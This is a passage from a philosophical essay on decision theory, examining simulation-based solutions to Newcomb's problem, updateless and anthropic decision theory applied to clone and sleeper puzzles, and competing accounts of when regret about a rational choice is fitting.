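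The calculation assumes that a simulation wants the real person to be rich, even though it won't get the money itself and the predictor will presumably switch it off. When a reader raised a related point, Aaronson stipulated that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the assumption at more length. If a simulation cared only about itself, its choice would make no difference to its fate, so it would reason as if it were the real person, and a causal theorist would again take both boxes. Neal finds this indifference to the real person bizarre in a simulation whose thoughts are nearly identical to hers and who is never sure of not being her. He suspects it may also be incoherent, because what counts as "me" changes from minute to minute, and a person who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care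 about her own future.

The other weak point is the assumption that prediction requires simulation. One of Aaronson's readers doubted that predicting one decision requires a complete copy. Aaronson answered that the chooser could make her decision depend on any feeling or memory she liked. Another reader replied that people can't do this, because their powers of calculation are limited. The first reader then pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it, so no copy would be needed and she might as well take both boxes. Aaronson conceded this with a joke.

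Neal's answer depends on how good the predictor is. Something with modest accuracy could sort people by age, upbringing or brain measurements and go by what similar people did before. Nobody simulates anyone, and Neal thinks that taking both boxes is right. For accuracy near 99.99% he thinks a simulation is unavoidable, since some people's choices turn on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation is conscious. Without that, a chooser who knows she is conscious knows she isn't the simulation, and Neal would again have her take both. He doubts that anyone could simulate every human chooser so closely, and quantum physics rules out a perfect duplicate. (He grants that a predictor could easily copy an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, but says that this is not the standard problem.)

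### How far the simulation argument reaches

Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in predictor problems generally, such beliefs could lead a causal theorist to do what looks best in advance, as a follower of UDT would. They start with a less accurate predictor, one that is right 75% of the time. It could work by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, and on tails it simulates the chooser and bases its prediction on what the simulation does. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one person choosing after heads and two after tails. A halfer gives herself a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and a thirder 1/3.

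With a million dollars at stake both of them take one box. A smaller prize separates them. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full. In advance, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so the best plan is to take one box. Here is how much better one-boxing looks to each kind of causal theorist once she is at the table:

Thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $167

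Halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

Only the thirder, not the halfer, follows the best plan, and the reason doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The value of a small change of plan is the sum of its effects everywhere the plan is followed, and the thirder rule weights each place by how often, on average, someone will be choosing there.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if everything that depends on the chooser's plan is an exact copy of her, a causal theorist who follows the thirder rule can always accept the plan that is best in advance. Once she expects to follow that plan, which may include randomising, no other act looks better to her. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to twins and predictors who resemble the chooser only loosely. It still holds if one could reproduce their behaviour by running a fixed number of simulations of her and responding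 to what the simulations do. With a generalised thirder rule, it also holds whenever their behaviour varies smoothly with her plan. If their behaviour varies continuously but not smoothly, she can get as close as she likes to the best plan by imagining more and more simulations.

These theorems show that the best plan is among the acceptable ones, but bad plans may be acceptable too. In one example, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who decides twice, with amnesia in between, and who tends to cooperate more the more she does. Three plans are acceptable to her: never cooperating, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The last is the best possible plan, worth about 2.19 units of utility in advance. The middle one is the worst possible plan, worth about 1.68, yet a causal theorist who expected to follow it would see no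 reason to change.

The guarantee also fails if a small change in the chooser's plan can make the twin's or predictor's behaviour jump. For example, under Nozick's rule that the box stays empty if the chooser randomises, a plan to take one box with certainty fills the box, but a plan to do so 99.9% of the time doesn't. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs would make the best plan acceptable. Beliefs are "reasonable", roughly, if the chooser gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. The proof also assumes that each copy randomises independently of the others.

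A causal theorist may still wonder why she should hold these beliefs. If the predictor runs simulations, she has Aaronson's reason. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify even with a prediction that involves no simulation, because it behaves exactly as she does. That is harder to accept when the predictor has only read her DNA or looked up her age. Neal does not go that far, and has her take both boxes against a predictor of that sort. The theorems show that some beliefs would lead her to the best plan, but this gives her no evidence that those beliefs are true.

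They don't settle the genie puzzle either. Cooper and colleagues assign each final outcome a single value, whoever the chooser turns out to be, but the selfish woman facing the genie values the same outcome at 100 if she is the original and at −1000 if she is a clone. Her wish is also evidence about which she is, whereas Neal's chooser has a one-half probability of being the copy whatever she decides, because the predictor runs its simulation in any case. Neal's chooser therefore has no immediate regret about taking one box. She might regret it only later, when she is spending the million and knows that she was the real person and would have gained another $1,000 by taking the second box.

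## Whose welfare counts when the choice decides who is a copy?

A follower of UDT can choose what to ask the genie for without deciding how likely she is to be a clone. She scores each wish by what would happen if everyone who decides as she does made it, rather than by what will happen to her. She then has to decide whose welfare to count, and her choice of wish depends on the answer.

### Scoring a plan that several people follow

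One of the readers who argued with Leong about the genie explained how to use UDT when there might be copies:

1. List the possible plans. With two possible observations and three possible acts, there are nine.
2. For each plan, imagine that everyone who decides as she does follows it, and work out what would happen. If chance plays a part, work out how likely each outcome is.
3. In each outcome, find the people whose welfare she cares about, and add up or average their welfare.
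4. Pick the plan with the highest expected score, and follow it.

The original and the clones all have the same experience in front of the genie, so there are only two plans to compare, leaving aside those that use a coin toss. If everyone wishes for eggs, there is only one person, who gets −10. If everyone wishes for the perfect life, one person gets 100 and 999 people get −1000 each.

| Whose welfare counts | Eggs | Perfect life |
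|---|---|---|
| The original and any clones, added up | −10 | −998,900 |
| The original and any clones, averaged | −10 | −998.9 |
| The original only | −10 | 100 |

So in both versions of the puzzle, the eggs are the better choice if the clones' welfare counts, and the perfect life is better if only the original's does.

Adding up welfare and averaging it can favor different choices. Suppose one wish gave the original person 10 units of welfare and created nobody, while another created 999 clones and gave all 1,000 people 1 unit each. The second wish would produce a higher total (1,000 instead of 10) but a lower average (1 instead of 10). Leong's reader linked this to the Sleeping Beauty dispute, matching thirders with adding and halfers with averaging.

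Someone who counts only the original's welfare should wish for the perfect life even in version B, where wishing for eggs would spare a clone. Once she has wished, she is almost certainly a clone, and the genie will torture her because she followed a plan that was good for someone else. Strangely, her choice looks like extreme altruism towards the original, although she made it because she refused to care about copies.

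The reader thought Leong's imperfect hitchhiker was easier, because there is only ever one hitchhiker to care about, and she does best by planning to pay. Leong objected by imagining 100 possible worlds, in one of which the driver rescues everybody. A hitchhiker who reaches town and won't pay must be in that world, so arguably she need only care about the hitchhiker there. The reader replied that a follower of UDT cares about every copy of herself that seemed possible at the start, whatever she has seen since. Leong then asked whether UDT simply assumes that she cares about them all.

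### The red rooms

Leong's next case tests whether "people I might be" could define the group that counts. There are 100 clones in 100 rooms, and only the woman in room 1 makes a choice that has any effect. A predictor foresees her choice. If she will choose A or B, it makes only her room red, and if she will choose C, it makes every room red. The chooser sees that her room is red.

| | Woman in room 1 | Each of the other 99 | Total |
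|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10 | −890 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | −1000 | −1000 | −100,000 |

There are 100 people whatever happens, so averaging gives the same ranking as adding.

Suppose that she counts only the people she might be. If only A and B are on offer, she knows from seeing red that she is in room 1, so she counts only herself and takes A for 100 instead of B for 50. If C is on offer too, everyone sees red under one of the available plans, so it may seem that she could be anyone in the 100 rooms. If all 100 people count, B beats A by 50 to −890. Adding C has then changed her choice between A and B, even though nobody would ever take C.

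The reply is that a follower of UDT should decide how much she cares about each person before she looks at the options. Let w be the weight she gives each of the other 99 relative to herself. Then A scores 100 − 990w and B scores 50, so A is better if w is below about one-twentieth, and B is better if w is above it. C scores −1000 − 99,000w, which is the worst of the three for any w of 0 or more, and it doesn't affect the comparison between A and B.

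Leong noticed that this requires someone who gives the others full weight to give up 50 for people she knows she isn't, since she knows she is in room 1 if she chooses B. The reader accepted this and offered a simpler case, in which someone makes two copies of you and asks one of them for $10 so that the other can have a million. The reader argued that the copy should pay, because you would want it to if you could settle the matter before the copying.

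Leong then considered semi-clones whose memories had differed from the chooser's from the start. She could never have been one of them, so it is unclear why she should care about them as much as about herself. He changed option C so that it would also replace their memories with hers. Someone who cares only about exact clones would then count 100 people when she scores C, but only herself when she scores A or B. She picks A whether or not C is available. She applies the same rule to every plan, even though the number of people it counts varies, and Leong agreed that this removes the difficulty. He had aimed the case at theories that require the same people to count under every plan.

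### Why the best plan for the sleepers is unstable

Concern for others also matters in the same reader's ten-sleepers case. If they all press button 1, only the first to wake gets a shock, for a total of −1. If they all press button 2, the first to wake gets a candy bar and the other nine get shocks, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Under UDT they should therefore press button 1, although the reader admitted that whoever pressed it would feel some regret.

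A selfish sleeper has reason to favour this plan beforehand. She has a one in ten chance of waking first, so she expects −0.1 if everyone presses button 1 and −0.8 if everyone presses button 2. But if she wakes and expects the others to keep to the plan, she must be the first, and button 2 would get her a candy bar instead of a shock. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only her own choice, so "everyone presses button 1" is not a Nash equilibrium.

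The reader compared this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version from *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone, who don't care about each other. If both confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, even though both would do better if they stayed silent.

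The sleepers' situation differs slightly because button 2 isn't always better. If the other nine are going to press button 2, a sleeper who wakes has only one chance in ten of being first and would rather press button 1. So neither "everyone presses 1" nor "everyone presses 2" is stable when the sleepers are selfish.

*UDT as a Nash equilibrium*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, connects this instability with what the players want. If all the players in a game agree on the value of each outcome, then everyone following UDT is a Nash equilibrium, and it gives them the highest expected utility they can get. The post excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma because the two prisoners value the same outcome differently, as selfish sleepers also do.

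If the sleepers have to pick one button for certain, caring about one another equally doesn't help. When the other nine are sure to press button 1, a sleeper who presses button 2 gets her candy without harming anybody, so even an altruist would press it. It does help if they can randomise. Their best shared plan is then to press button 2 one time in nine, which improves the total from −1 to about −0.89. Someone who wakes under this plan is equally likely to be the first or one of the later nine. If she is first, pressing button 2 is better for her by 2 and gives the others one extra shock on average, a net gain of 1. If she is one of the later nine, it gives her a shock, a loss of 1. The gain and loss balance, so an altruist has no reason to depart from the plan, but a selfish sleeper ignores the shock to the others and presses button 2.

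Leong's objection, that the case still needs sleepers who all decide alike, also affects the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing for a Nash equilibrium means imagining that one player changes her choice while the others keep theirs, which can't happen if the players always decide alike.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, thinks this makes cooperation the obvious choice between perfect twins. In his example, two identical deterministic programs receive identical inputs, and each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. Each wants money only for itself. They must make the same choice, so either both get a million or both get a thousand, and Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand. A follower of CDT takes it anyway. If she puts the chance that her twin will send the million at 1%, she expects $11,000 from taking the thousand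 and $10,000 from cooperating. Carlsmith objects that the $10,000 figure is wrong, because if she cooperates she is certain to get the million.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this rules out too much. If the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is also impossible, because the program was never going to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks every choice in a deterministic world is like this. The future was already settled, and people still have to decide without knowing what they will decide.

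Even if Carlsmith is right about the twins, his argument doesn't remove the sleeper's regret. A twin who cooperates gets a million because the other twin cooperates too, so she doesn't need to care about anyone else. A sleeper who presses button 1 learns that she was first, and the first sleeper would have got the candy bar by pressing button 2, whether or not the others would have done the same. The woman who wished for eggs is in the same position.

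### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

If the answer depends so heavily on who cares about whom, it may be better to start with whom people care about and leave out the probabilities of being one person or another. Armstrong (2011) takes this approach to Sleeping Beauty in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. (In "anthropic" problems, people reason from the fact that they exist and can ask the question.) Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

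Let the price be £x. She wakes once after heads and loses x. She wakes twice after tails and makes 1 − x each time. If she adds up the welfare of everyone who wakes, treating her Monday and Tuesday selves as separate people, the plan of buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she should pay up to about 67p. If she averages their welfare instead, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

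so she should pay up to 50p. She bets like a thirder in the one case and a halfer in the other, but she has used only the fair coin and her own values. Her bets therefore can't show which credence she has.

*Against Self-Location* (2024) describes five copies of a sleeping person who are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. While they are in comas, each receives food in proportion to her number, so they wake with very different masses. Before learning anything about her size, each has to bet on her own number, and they all bet alike. To win the most money overall, they should bet on 1, since two of them will be right. But if winnings count in proportion to the winner's mass, and the copy with the 10 has more than twice the mass of a copy with a 1, they should all bet on 10. They would then be betting as if each thought she was probably the largest. Hardly anyone weights welfare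 by body mass, but the example shows that a change in how much each copy's welfare counts can have the same effect on a bet as a change in belief.

Armstrong uses this to explain a weakness of the self-sampling assumption, which is that its answers depend on a somewhat arbitrary reference class. Suppose Beauty averages over the people who wake and some bystanders whom the bet doesn't affect. She pays up to 50p with no bystanders, up to about 65p with ten, and almost 67p with a great many. Choosing a reference class here looks like choosing whom to care about, which makes it less surprising that the choice affects her bets.

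The approach also makes one of the thirder's stranger commitments easier to accept. If the universe contained either one philosopher of a certain kind or a trillion trillion of them, and physics made neither more likely, a thirder who was one of these philosophers would be almost certain that he lived in the crowded universe. According to Armstrong, a philosopher who cares only about himself should bet at even odds. One who cares equally about all the philosophers can accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if the universe is crowded, a trillion trillion people win the bet.

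Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong considers a variant in which only one of two possible people, Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, is created after heads, and both are created after tails. If Beauty defines herself by her body, she is indifferent to what happens in a world that contains only Snow White. The coupon is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) to her, and she pays up to 67p. If she defines herself by her psychology, she cares about whoever exists after heads, since that person would be mentally just like her, and she pays up to 50p.

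This difference matters much more in the genie case. A woman who cares only about the person with her body wants the perfect life if hers is the original body. If hers is a clone's body, it exists only because the original wished for the perfect life, and she would rather everyone had wished for eggs, if never existing counts as zero. The original and the clones would all say they want "whatever is best for me", but they want different plans and all have to follow the same one.

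This limits what Armstrong can derive from consistency over time. If the copies share a goal, Beauty can decide on Sunday what they should all do, and none of them has a reason to depart from that plan. Selfish copies don't share a goal, so for them he adds a principle that people should decide alike in two situations if the set-up, the possible combinations of choices, and everyone's payoffs are the same. He admits that a causal theorist could object because the principle, like an evidential theorist, leaves out combinations in which identical people choose differently. He defends it by arguing that selfish people would all gain if they all agreed to follow it.

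Armstrong's full theory, anthropic decision theory, also covers people who aren't identical. He calls a restriction on the choices that two people could jointly make a "linking", and a linking is "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both believe it. For example, two identical prisoners who share a belief about their choices will reason from it in the same way and choose alike. The belief that they will choose alike is therefore self-confirming, while the belief that they will choose differently would prove false. A follower of the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would also accept it, then picks the act with the highest expected utility given that linking. This calculation uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

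Armstrong's account is more precise than Leong's description of semi-clones as agents who use the same procedure. An altruist and a selfish person might both follow Armstrong's theory, but they would choose differently even if both believed they would choose alike, so they can't count on each other. The theory is incomplete, though, because Armstrong sets aside the problem of how people with different interests agree to divide the gains when they could cooperate in several ways.

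### Is concern for copies a premise or a conclusion?

Armstrong presents his theory as a version of UDT for these problems, and both theories seem to take the chooser's concern for others as given. When Leong pressed his reader on semi-clones, the reader replied that UDT can take any "measure of caring" and find the best plan according to it. If so, UDT implies that the woman facing the genie should wish for eggs if she cares about her clones, but not that she ought to care about them.

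Some defenders of UDT think that the theory gives her a reason to care. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday until she finds out: "You're all your copies at once." If the woman facing the genie is all of her copies, torture for the clones is torture for her, and self-interest is enough reason to wish for eggs. But this assumes that she should identify with everyone who decides as she does. Someone who thinks she is one particular person, and merely doesn't know which, has no reason yet to accept that assumption.

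A better argument starts from what the sleeper would have wanted earlier. If she is selfish and doesn't yet know whether she will wake first, she wants everyone to press button 1, for her own sake. If she then keeps to that plan, she acts as though she cared about the other nine, even if she doesn't. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is unstable for a similar reason, since people who could change their definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

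This is harder to apply to the genie. Each sleeper existed beforehand and had one chance in ten of being first, but before the genie acts there is only one woman, and it isn't clear that she has any chance of becoming a clone. If she identifies with her body, she knows she will be the original, so her selfish advice to everyone who later remembers being her is to wish for the perfect life. If she identifies with anyone who will have her memories, she expects nearly all her future selves to be clones, so her advice is to wish for eggs. She has to decide whether the clones count before she knows what her self-interest is, so her earlier self-interest can't settle the question. Semi-clones keep their own memories, so she doesn't even share memories with them as a reason to count them.

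So the derivation works for the sleepers but needs an extra premise for the genie. UDT also doesn't rule out selfishness altogether. The post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes one way to design a selfish agent, which is to include a detailed description of the agent in its fixed values. A woman built like this could follow UDT and care only about the person born in a certain town on a certain day. She would wish for the perfect life, and if she turned out to be a clone, her values would give her no reason to object.

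Hardly anyone is selfish in that way. A person who finds out that she is a clone doesn't keep caring only about the original, because "me" now refers to the clone. UDT doesn't accommodate this kind of concern, which shifts to whoever the chooser discovers she is. The selfish woman who wishes for eggs has this concern. Before her wish, "me" might have meant any of a thousand people, but afterwards it means only the original, who could have had a perfect life.

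## What exactly is regretted when someone regrets a rational choice?

Someone who wishes for eggs and then wishes she hadn't judges that another act would have been better. But people also say they regret a choice when they are only sorry that it turned out badly or that they had to make it. Predictor puzzles make these three attitudes easy to confuse, because the chooser's character affects the situation she faces, and her act is evidence about both her character and the situation.

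### Four objects of regret

Suppose a friend offers a woman a bet. She draws a ball blindly from a bag of nine white balls and one black ball. She wins £20 if the ball is white and loses £100 if it is black. Her average gain from the bet is 0.9 × £20 − 0.1 × £100 = £8. She values every pound equally, so she accepts, and she draws the black ball.

She can now be sorry about four different things, and so can Rachel, James Joyce's two-boxer, who has found the opaque box empty.

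| What she is sorry about | The woman who lost the bet | The two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | She lost £100 | She got only $1,000 |
| Her situation | The bag had a black ball in it | The opaque box was empty |
| Her act | She accepted the bet | She took both boxes |
| Her character | She is someone who takes a risk when the odds are good | She is someone the predictor expects to take both |

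Someone can be sorry about the outcome of an act, or about the situation she was in, without regretting the act. A patient can be sorry that an operation hurt, or that she needed one, and still be glad she agreed to it. Only regret about the act involves judging that another available act would have been better. The woman who lost the bet is right to judge this, since declining would have saved her £100. Rachel, whose opaque box was empty, would be wrong to judge it, at least if we hold the box's contents fixed.

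It still doesn't follow that the woman should have declined the bet. Given that the ball was black, declining was better by £100. Given only that one ball in ten was black, which is all she knew when she chose, declining was worse by £8. Her regret is accurate about what would have happened, but it is not a criticism of how she decided. (Psychologists call the habit of treating it as one outcome bias.)

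Regret about character is harder to assess. A timid woman would have kept her £100 on this occasion, but she would also turn down the next hundred bets of this kind and end up about £800 poorer on average. So the loser has little reason to wish she were timid. Rachel has a much better reason to wish she were the sort of person who refuses the $1,000, because the predictor nearly always leaves such people $1 million. Yudkowsky and the two-boxers disagree mainly about whether that wish also counts against her act.

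### Regretting an act that was not a mistake

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could rightly regret an action even if they had done nothing wrong. In his essay "Moral Luck", a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Scarre (2017), in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, explains that for Williams all regret involves a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise". A bystander can have that thought about the accident. The driver also thinks that he was the one who did it, and Williams called his feeling agent-regret.

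Williams argued that we would try to console the driver by telling him he wasn't to blame, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily. He thought that no one, however clear-headed, could detach herself from everything she does unintentionally and still be an agent in the full sense.

The driver may regret several things. Scarre points out that the driver can find no fault with his driving and still think, "If only I had taken another road." That is regret about an act, like that of the woman who lost the bet. He can also think, "If only the child had stayed off the road," which is regret about the situation and no different from a bystander's.

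In another of Williams's examples, an explorer called Jim has to choose between shooting one innocent hostage himself and standing by while soldiers kill twenty. If he shoots and believes that he was right to, he may think it would have been better if he had not faced that choice, without ever thinking it would have been better to refuse. Scarre gives a milder case with the same structure. An heir has to sell either a Rubens or a Rembrandt to pay inheritance tax. He sells the Rubens and misses it, but doesn't think he should have sold the Rembrandt instead.

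McQueen (2017), in *When Should we Regret?*, rejects Williams's verdict on the driver. His example is Sarah, who is alert, driving at a sensible speed and not listening to music. She has no sign that there are children nearby until one runs out in front of her. McQueen asks what she is supposed to reproach herself for. She may be horrified, and deeply sorry that the child is hurt, but she had no reason to drive differently and has none to do so in future. If she feels agent-regret, he thinks she should resist it.

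This objection depends on what agent-regret is. McQueen takes it to include self-reproach, which Sarah has done nothing to deserve. But Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, notes that Williams meant agent-regret to differ from remorse in not involving self-blame. If so, Sarah can be in pain because it was she who hit the child, without blaming herself.

### Whether to regret one's deeds at all

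Bittner (1992) went much further in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, arguing that regretting one's deeds is never reasonable, even when they were wrong. Someone who has acted badly has already made things worse, and regretting it adds her own misery to the harm. Bittner's reasonable person admits what she did and pays full attention to her mistakes, but she moves on without pain. She may even see her past more accurately, because regret doesn't distort her view of it. Bittner answered the complaint that she is disowning part of herself by arguing that she can truthfully say she did the thing and is no longer "in it".

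McQueen has two objections to Bittner. First, the pain is useful, because people who expect to suffer for their mistakes take more care to avoid them. Second, Bittner separates judgement from feeling too sharply. If someone apologised for hurting you and added that he didn't regret it, you might doubt that he thought he had done wrong. Scarre similarly asks how you would feel if someone who had done you a great injury told you that he had moved on and felt no regret.

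These objections are strongest where someone has wronged another person. They are weaker against Bittner's advice to a woman who asked a genie for eggs, because she owes nobody an apology and may never meet a genie again. She might well be happier if she stopped feeling bad about her wish. But Bittner's reasonable person still recognises her mistakes, so his argument doesn't solve the genie puzzle. Even if the woman feels no pain, she can still recognise that the other wish would have been better.

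McQueen's position lies between those of Williams and Bittner. He thinks people should reject regret about decisions that were justified when they made them, and accept regret about decisions that weren't. A decision is justified in his sense if it was supported by reasons that came from the person's values and commitments at the time, and that she could have been aware of while deliberating.

He illustrates this with four people:

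- Sam loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and is sick. She should reject her regret, because she couldn't have known how the dish would affect her.
- David knows that he gets drunk quickly and behaves badly, but orders a strong cocktail to impress a date. He should accept his regret, since he had all the relevant information.
- Kim, who is 48, enjoyed investment banking until recently and now wishes she had spent her life as an environmental activist. She should reject her regret, because her career suited the person she was when she chose it. (She still has good reason to change jobs.)
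- Joe wanted to study music but studied physics to please his parents. He should accept his regret, because he was acting against his own values even then.

McQueen argues that misplaced regret leads to worse decisions. If Sam goes on regretting the exotic dish, she may order something familiar that she doesn't much like on her next visit, and miss a dish she would have loved. He uses this argument against the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who holds that regretting an act involves an intention, formed with hindsight, about how one would act if the situation arose again. The woman who lost £100 illustrates the problem. She should decline the bet if she could replay the same draw knowing that the ball would be black, but she should accept if she will be drawing a fresh ball from the same bag. In that case, a resolution to decline would cost her £8 on average.

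In his 2024 book *Regret*, McQueen says that the main function of regret is to improve future decisions. Lewis (2025), in a review also titled *Regret*, doubts this. Someone who gets a date's name tattooed on her arm and immediately regrets it mainly wants to remove the tattoo, or to cover it up if she can't afford removal. Choosing her next tattoo more wisely matters less to her. Doing better next time also doesn't make the regret go away. A father who regrets spending too little time with his first child has no less reason to regret it after spending plenty of time with his second.

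Lewis's description fits the woman who wished for eggs. If she follows EDT and meets another such genie tomorrow, she will again not know whether she is the original, and she will again ask for eggs. So she learns nothing from her regret about future wishes, but she would dearly like to take this one back. Even if the genie allowed that, she couldn't safely do it, because the genie would presumably forecast her final wish, and by switching to the perfect life she would learn that she was almost certainly a clone.

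On McQueen's account, whether she should accept her regret depends on whether her wish was justified when she made it. The wish was justified under EDT, but it wasn't justified under CDT, at least in the version where the genie tortures its clones whatever they wish. An evidential and a causal theorist could therefore both accept McQueen's account and still give her opposite advice.

She also differs from Sam and Sarah in that nothing has surprised her. Sam couldn't have known that the dish would make her ill, whereas the woman facing the genie could tell, before she wished for eggs, that she would regret it. Frank Arntzenius's principle of Desire Reflection concerns whether a foreseeable regret of this kind already counts against a choice.

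### Does regret require a belief that one chose wrongly?

McQueen thinks that it does, and others agree. Scarre quotes the philosopher Carla Bagnoli on a usage found among decision theorists, for which she cites Sugden's *Regret, recrimination and rationality* (1985). In this usage, to regret a decision is to come to believe that it was an error of judgement and was wrong at the time. By that definition, the woman who lost £100 on a good bet has nothing to regret, and nobody can regret a choice while still believing that it was rational.

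Richardson defends a much broader definition. A person regrets something when she takes it to be settled, something she values is worse off than it would have been under some other possibility, and the comparison makes her uncomfortable. She needn't believe that anyone made a mistake. Someone who opens a box and finds £1 may regret that she didn't open the one next to it, which held £100. She may also regret that the box held no food, if she is hungry, or that a dead friend who would have laughed wasn't there to see it.

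Richardson also discusses the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who is content with his career but feels a sense of loss when he imagines having been a doctor or a poet. Setiya doesn't think he chose wrongly, and he calls the feeling "not unlike regret", but Richardson sees no reason not to call it regret.

Daniel Jacobson, who thinks that regret concerns one's own errors, argues that the broad view makes regret fitting for too many people. He holds that Neville Chamberlain was in a special position to regret appeasing Hitler at Munich, but if regret could be about any unfortunate state of affairs, Churchill or a historian working today would have just as much standing to regret it. Richardson replies that whether regret is fitting depends on what a person values and how events affected it. Many people have reason to regret the Munich agreement, but only Chamberlain could regret having made it himself,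 or regret it because he had wanted history to remember him as a great statesman.

Jacobson also argues that the function of regret is to make people change their policies, a change that would be pointless for a driver who did nothing wrong. Richardson doubts that regret has one defining function, and notes that it often serves this one badly, since people can feel terrible and do nothing more about it.

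Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "regret". Neither McQueen nor Richardson thinks the lorry driver chose badly. McQueen thinks the driver shouldn't feel regret, but Lewis reports that McQueen accepts horror, distress, sadness and dismay as fitting. Richardson would count at least some of those feelings as regret.

However we define regret, a person can believe that another act would have been better without believing that she chose wrongly. In Leong's version of the genie puzzle, the chooser has only the first, weaker belief. The woman who wished for eggs knows that the perfect life would have been better by 110 units. She would need a further argument to conclude that she ought to have wished for it before she knew who she was.

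*Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (Schroeder 2019) describes one candidate for that argument in a note. It combines two ideas. The first is that rational regret should match what one can rationally judge, looking back, that one ought to have done. The second is that present judgements about what one ought to do should fit the judgements one expects to make later. But "ought to have done" can be relative to what the chooser knew then or to what she knows now. The woman who lost the bet ought to have declined only in the second sense, which takes the black ball into account. If regret follows that sense of "ought", it can be rational without being evidence of a bad decision.

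### Wishing to have been less rational

Yudkowsky argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that one kind of regret does reveal a mistake. If someone wishes that her standard of rationality had recommended a different choice, he thinks she should change the standard. "Rational agents should WIN," he writes, meaning that they should get as much as they can of whatever they value, including other people's happiness if they value that. In his view, a theory of rational choice is only a means to this, and its followers should drop it if the choices it recommends predictably leave them worse off.

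Yudkowsky allows that a rational person can envy others for many things. If a powerful being gave a million dollars to everyone with a certain gene, people without the gene could wish they had it and have no reason to blame themselves. The same would be true if the being paid only people who listed their options in English and took the last one alphabetically, because it would be rewarding a method of choosing and not the choice. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds only to the choice it expects, not the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky therefore tells Rachel, "Just do the act you envy," because she could make that choice herself.

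He makes the wish more vivid with a case in which your daughter has a disease that is fatal 90% of the time. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He expects you to wish desperately that taking only the opaque box were the reasonable choice. You might spend an extra hour looking for an argument that it is. He finds this odd because people ordinarily reason to find out which choice is best, and you would already know which conclusion you wanted.

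The two-boxer gives the same reply that Rachel gave Irene, the one-boxer. Rachel envies Irene's disposition and the options that came with it, but not her act. If the predictor was right about both women, Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. With Irene's options, Rachel would have taken the $1,001,000. Higher stakes make her wish more strongly that the opaque box is full, but they give her no reason to leave the other box behind.

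Causal theorists can even agree that Rachel should have made herself a refuser. As Yudkowsky says, they accept that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her ought to, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill the box. If Rachel had this opportunity and ignored it, she can regret an act after all, her earlier failure to bind herself, though she can't correct it once the boxes are in front of her.

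Yudkowsky would answer that "disposition" is an unhelpful word, because Rachel and Irene need not differ in anything except what they choose. This is most convincing if the predictor never errs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one two-boxer in a hundred gets $1,001,000 because the predictor wrongly expected her to take only one box. She made the same choice as Rachel and is richer than Irene. Rachel can point to her as evidence that the predictor pays according to its prediction, which usually but not always matches what people do. If the predictor is infallible, no such person exists, and it is much harder to say what Rachel envies apart from Irene's choice.

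Rachel's envy doesn't settle the dispute between evidential and causal theorists, because they already disagree about whether she should hold the forecast fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Whether she envies an act or a set of options depends on the answer.

The advice to do the act one envies is also hard to follow in the genie case. Suppose the genie has made its offer to many women. An original who wished for eggs can envy another original who wished for the perfect life and got it, since the two women differed only in their wishes. In the version where wishing for eggs would have spared a clone, a clone facing torture can envy the woman who wished for eggs, again only for her wish.

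### Regret as a cost

Economists use "regret" in another sense. In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published "regret theory", in which people foresee how they will feel if another option turns out better and take that feeling into account when they choose. Bell (1982) suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that expected utility theory sometimes seems to fail because it describes outcomes only in terms of money. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel a sense of loss, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling.

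In a simple version, the value of an option A is

value(A) = Σ P(S) × [u(A and S) − r(A and S)]

where r is the cost of the regret she would feel in state S, and is zero if no other option would have done better. (Loomes and Sugden also count the pleasure of having chosen well, which this version leaves out.)

Take the bet with the ten balls again. Suppose the woman would mind being £100 worse off than she might have been as much as losing another £150. She would mind being £20 worse off only as much as losing another £5. If she accepts, she feels regret when the ball is black. If she declines and her friend draws a ball anyway, she feels regret when it is white.

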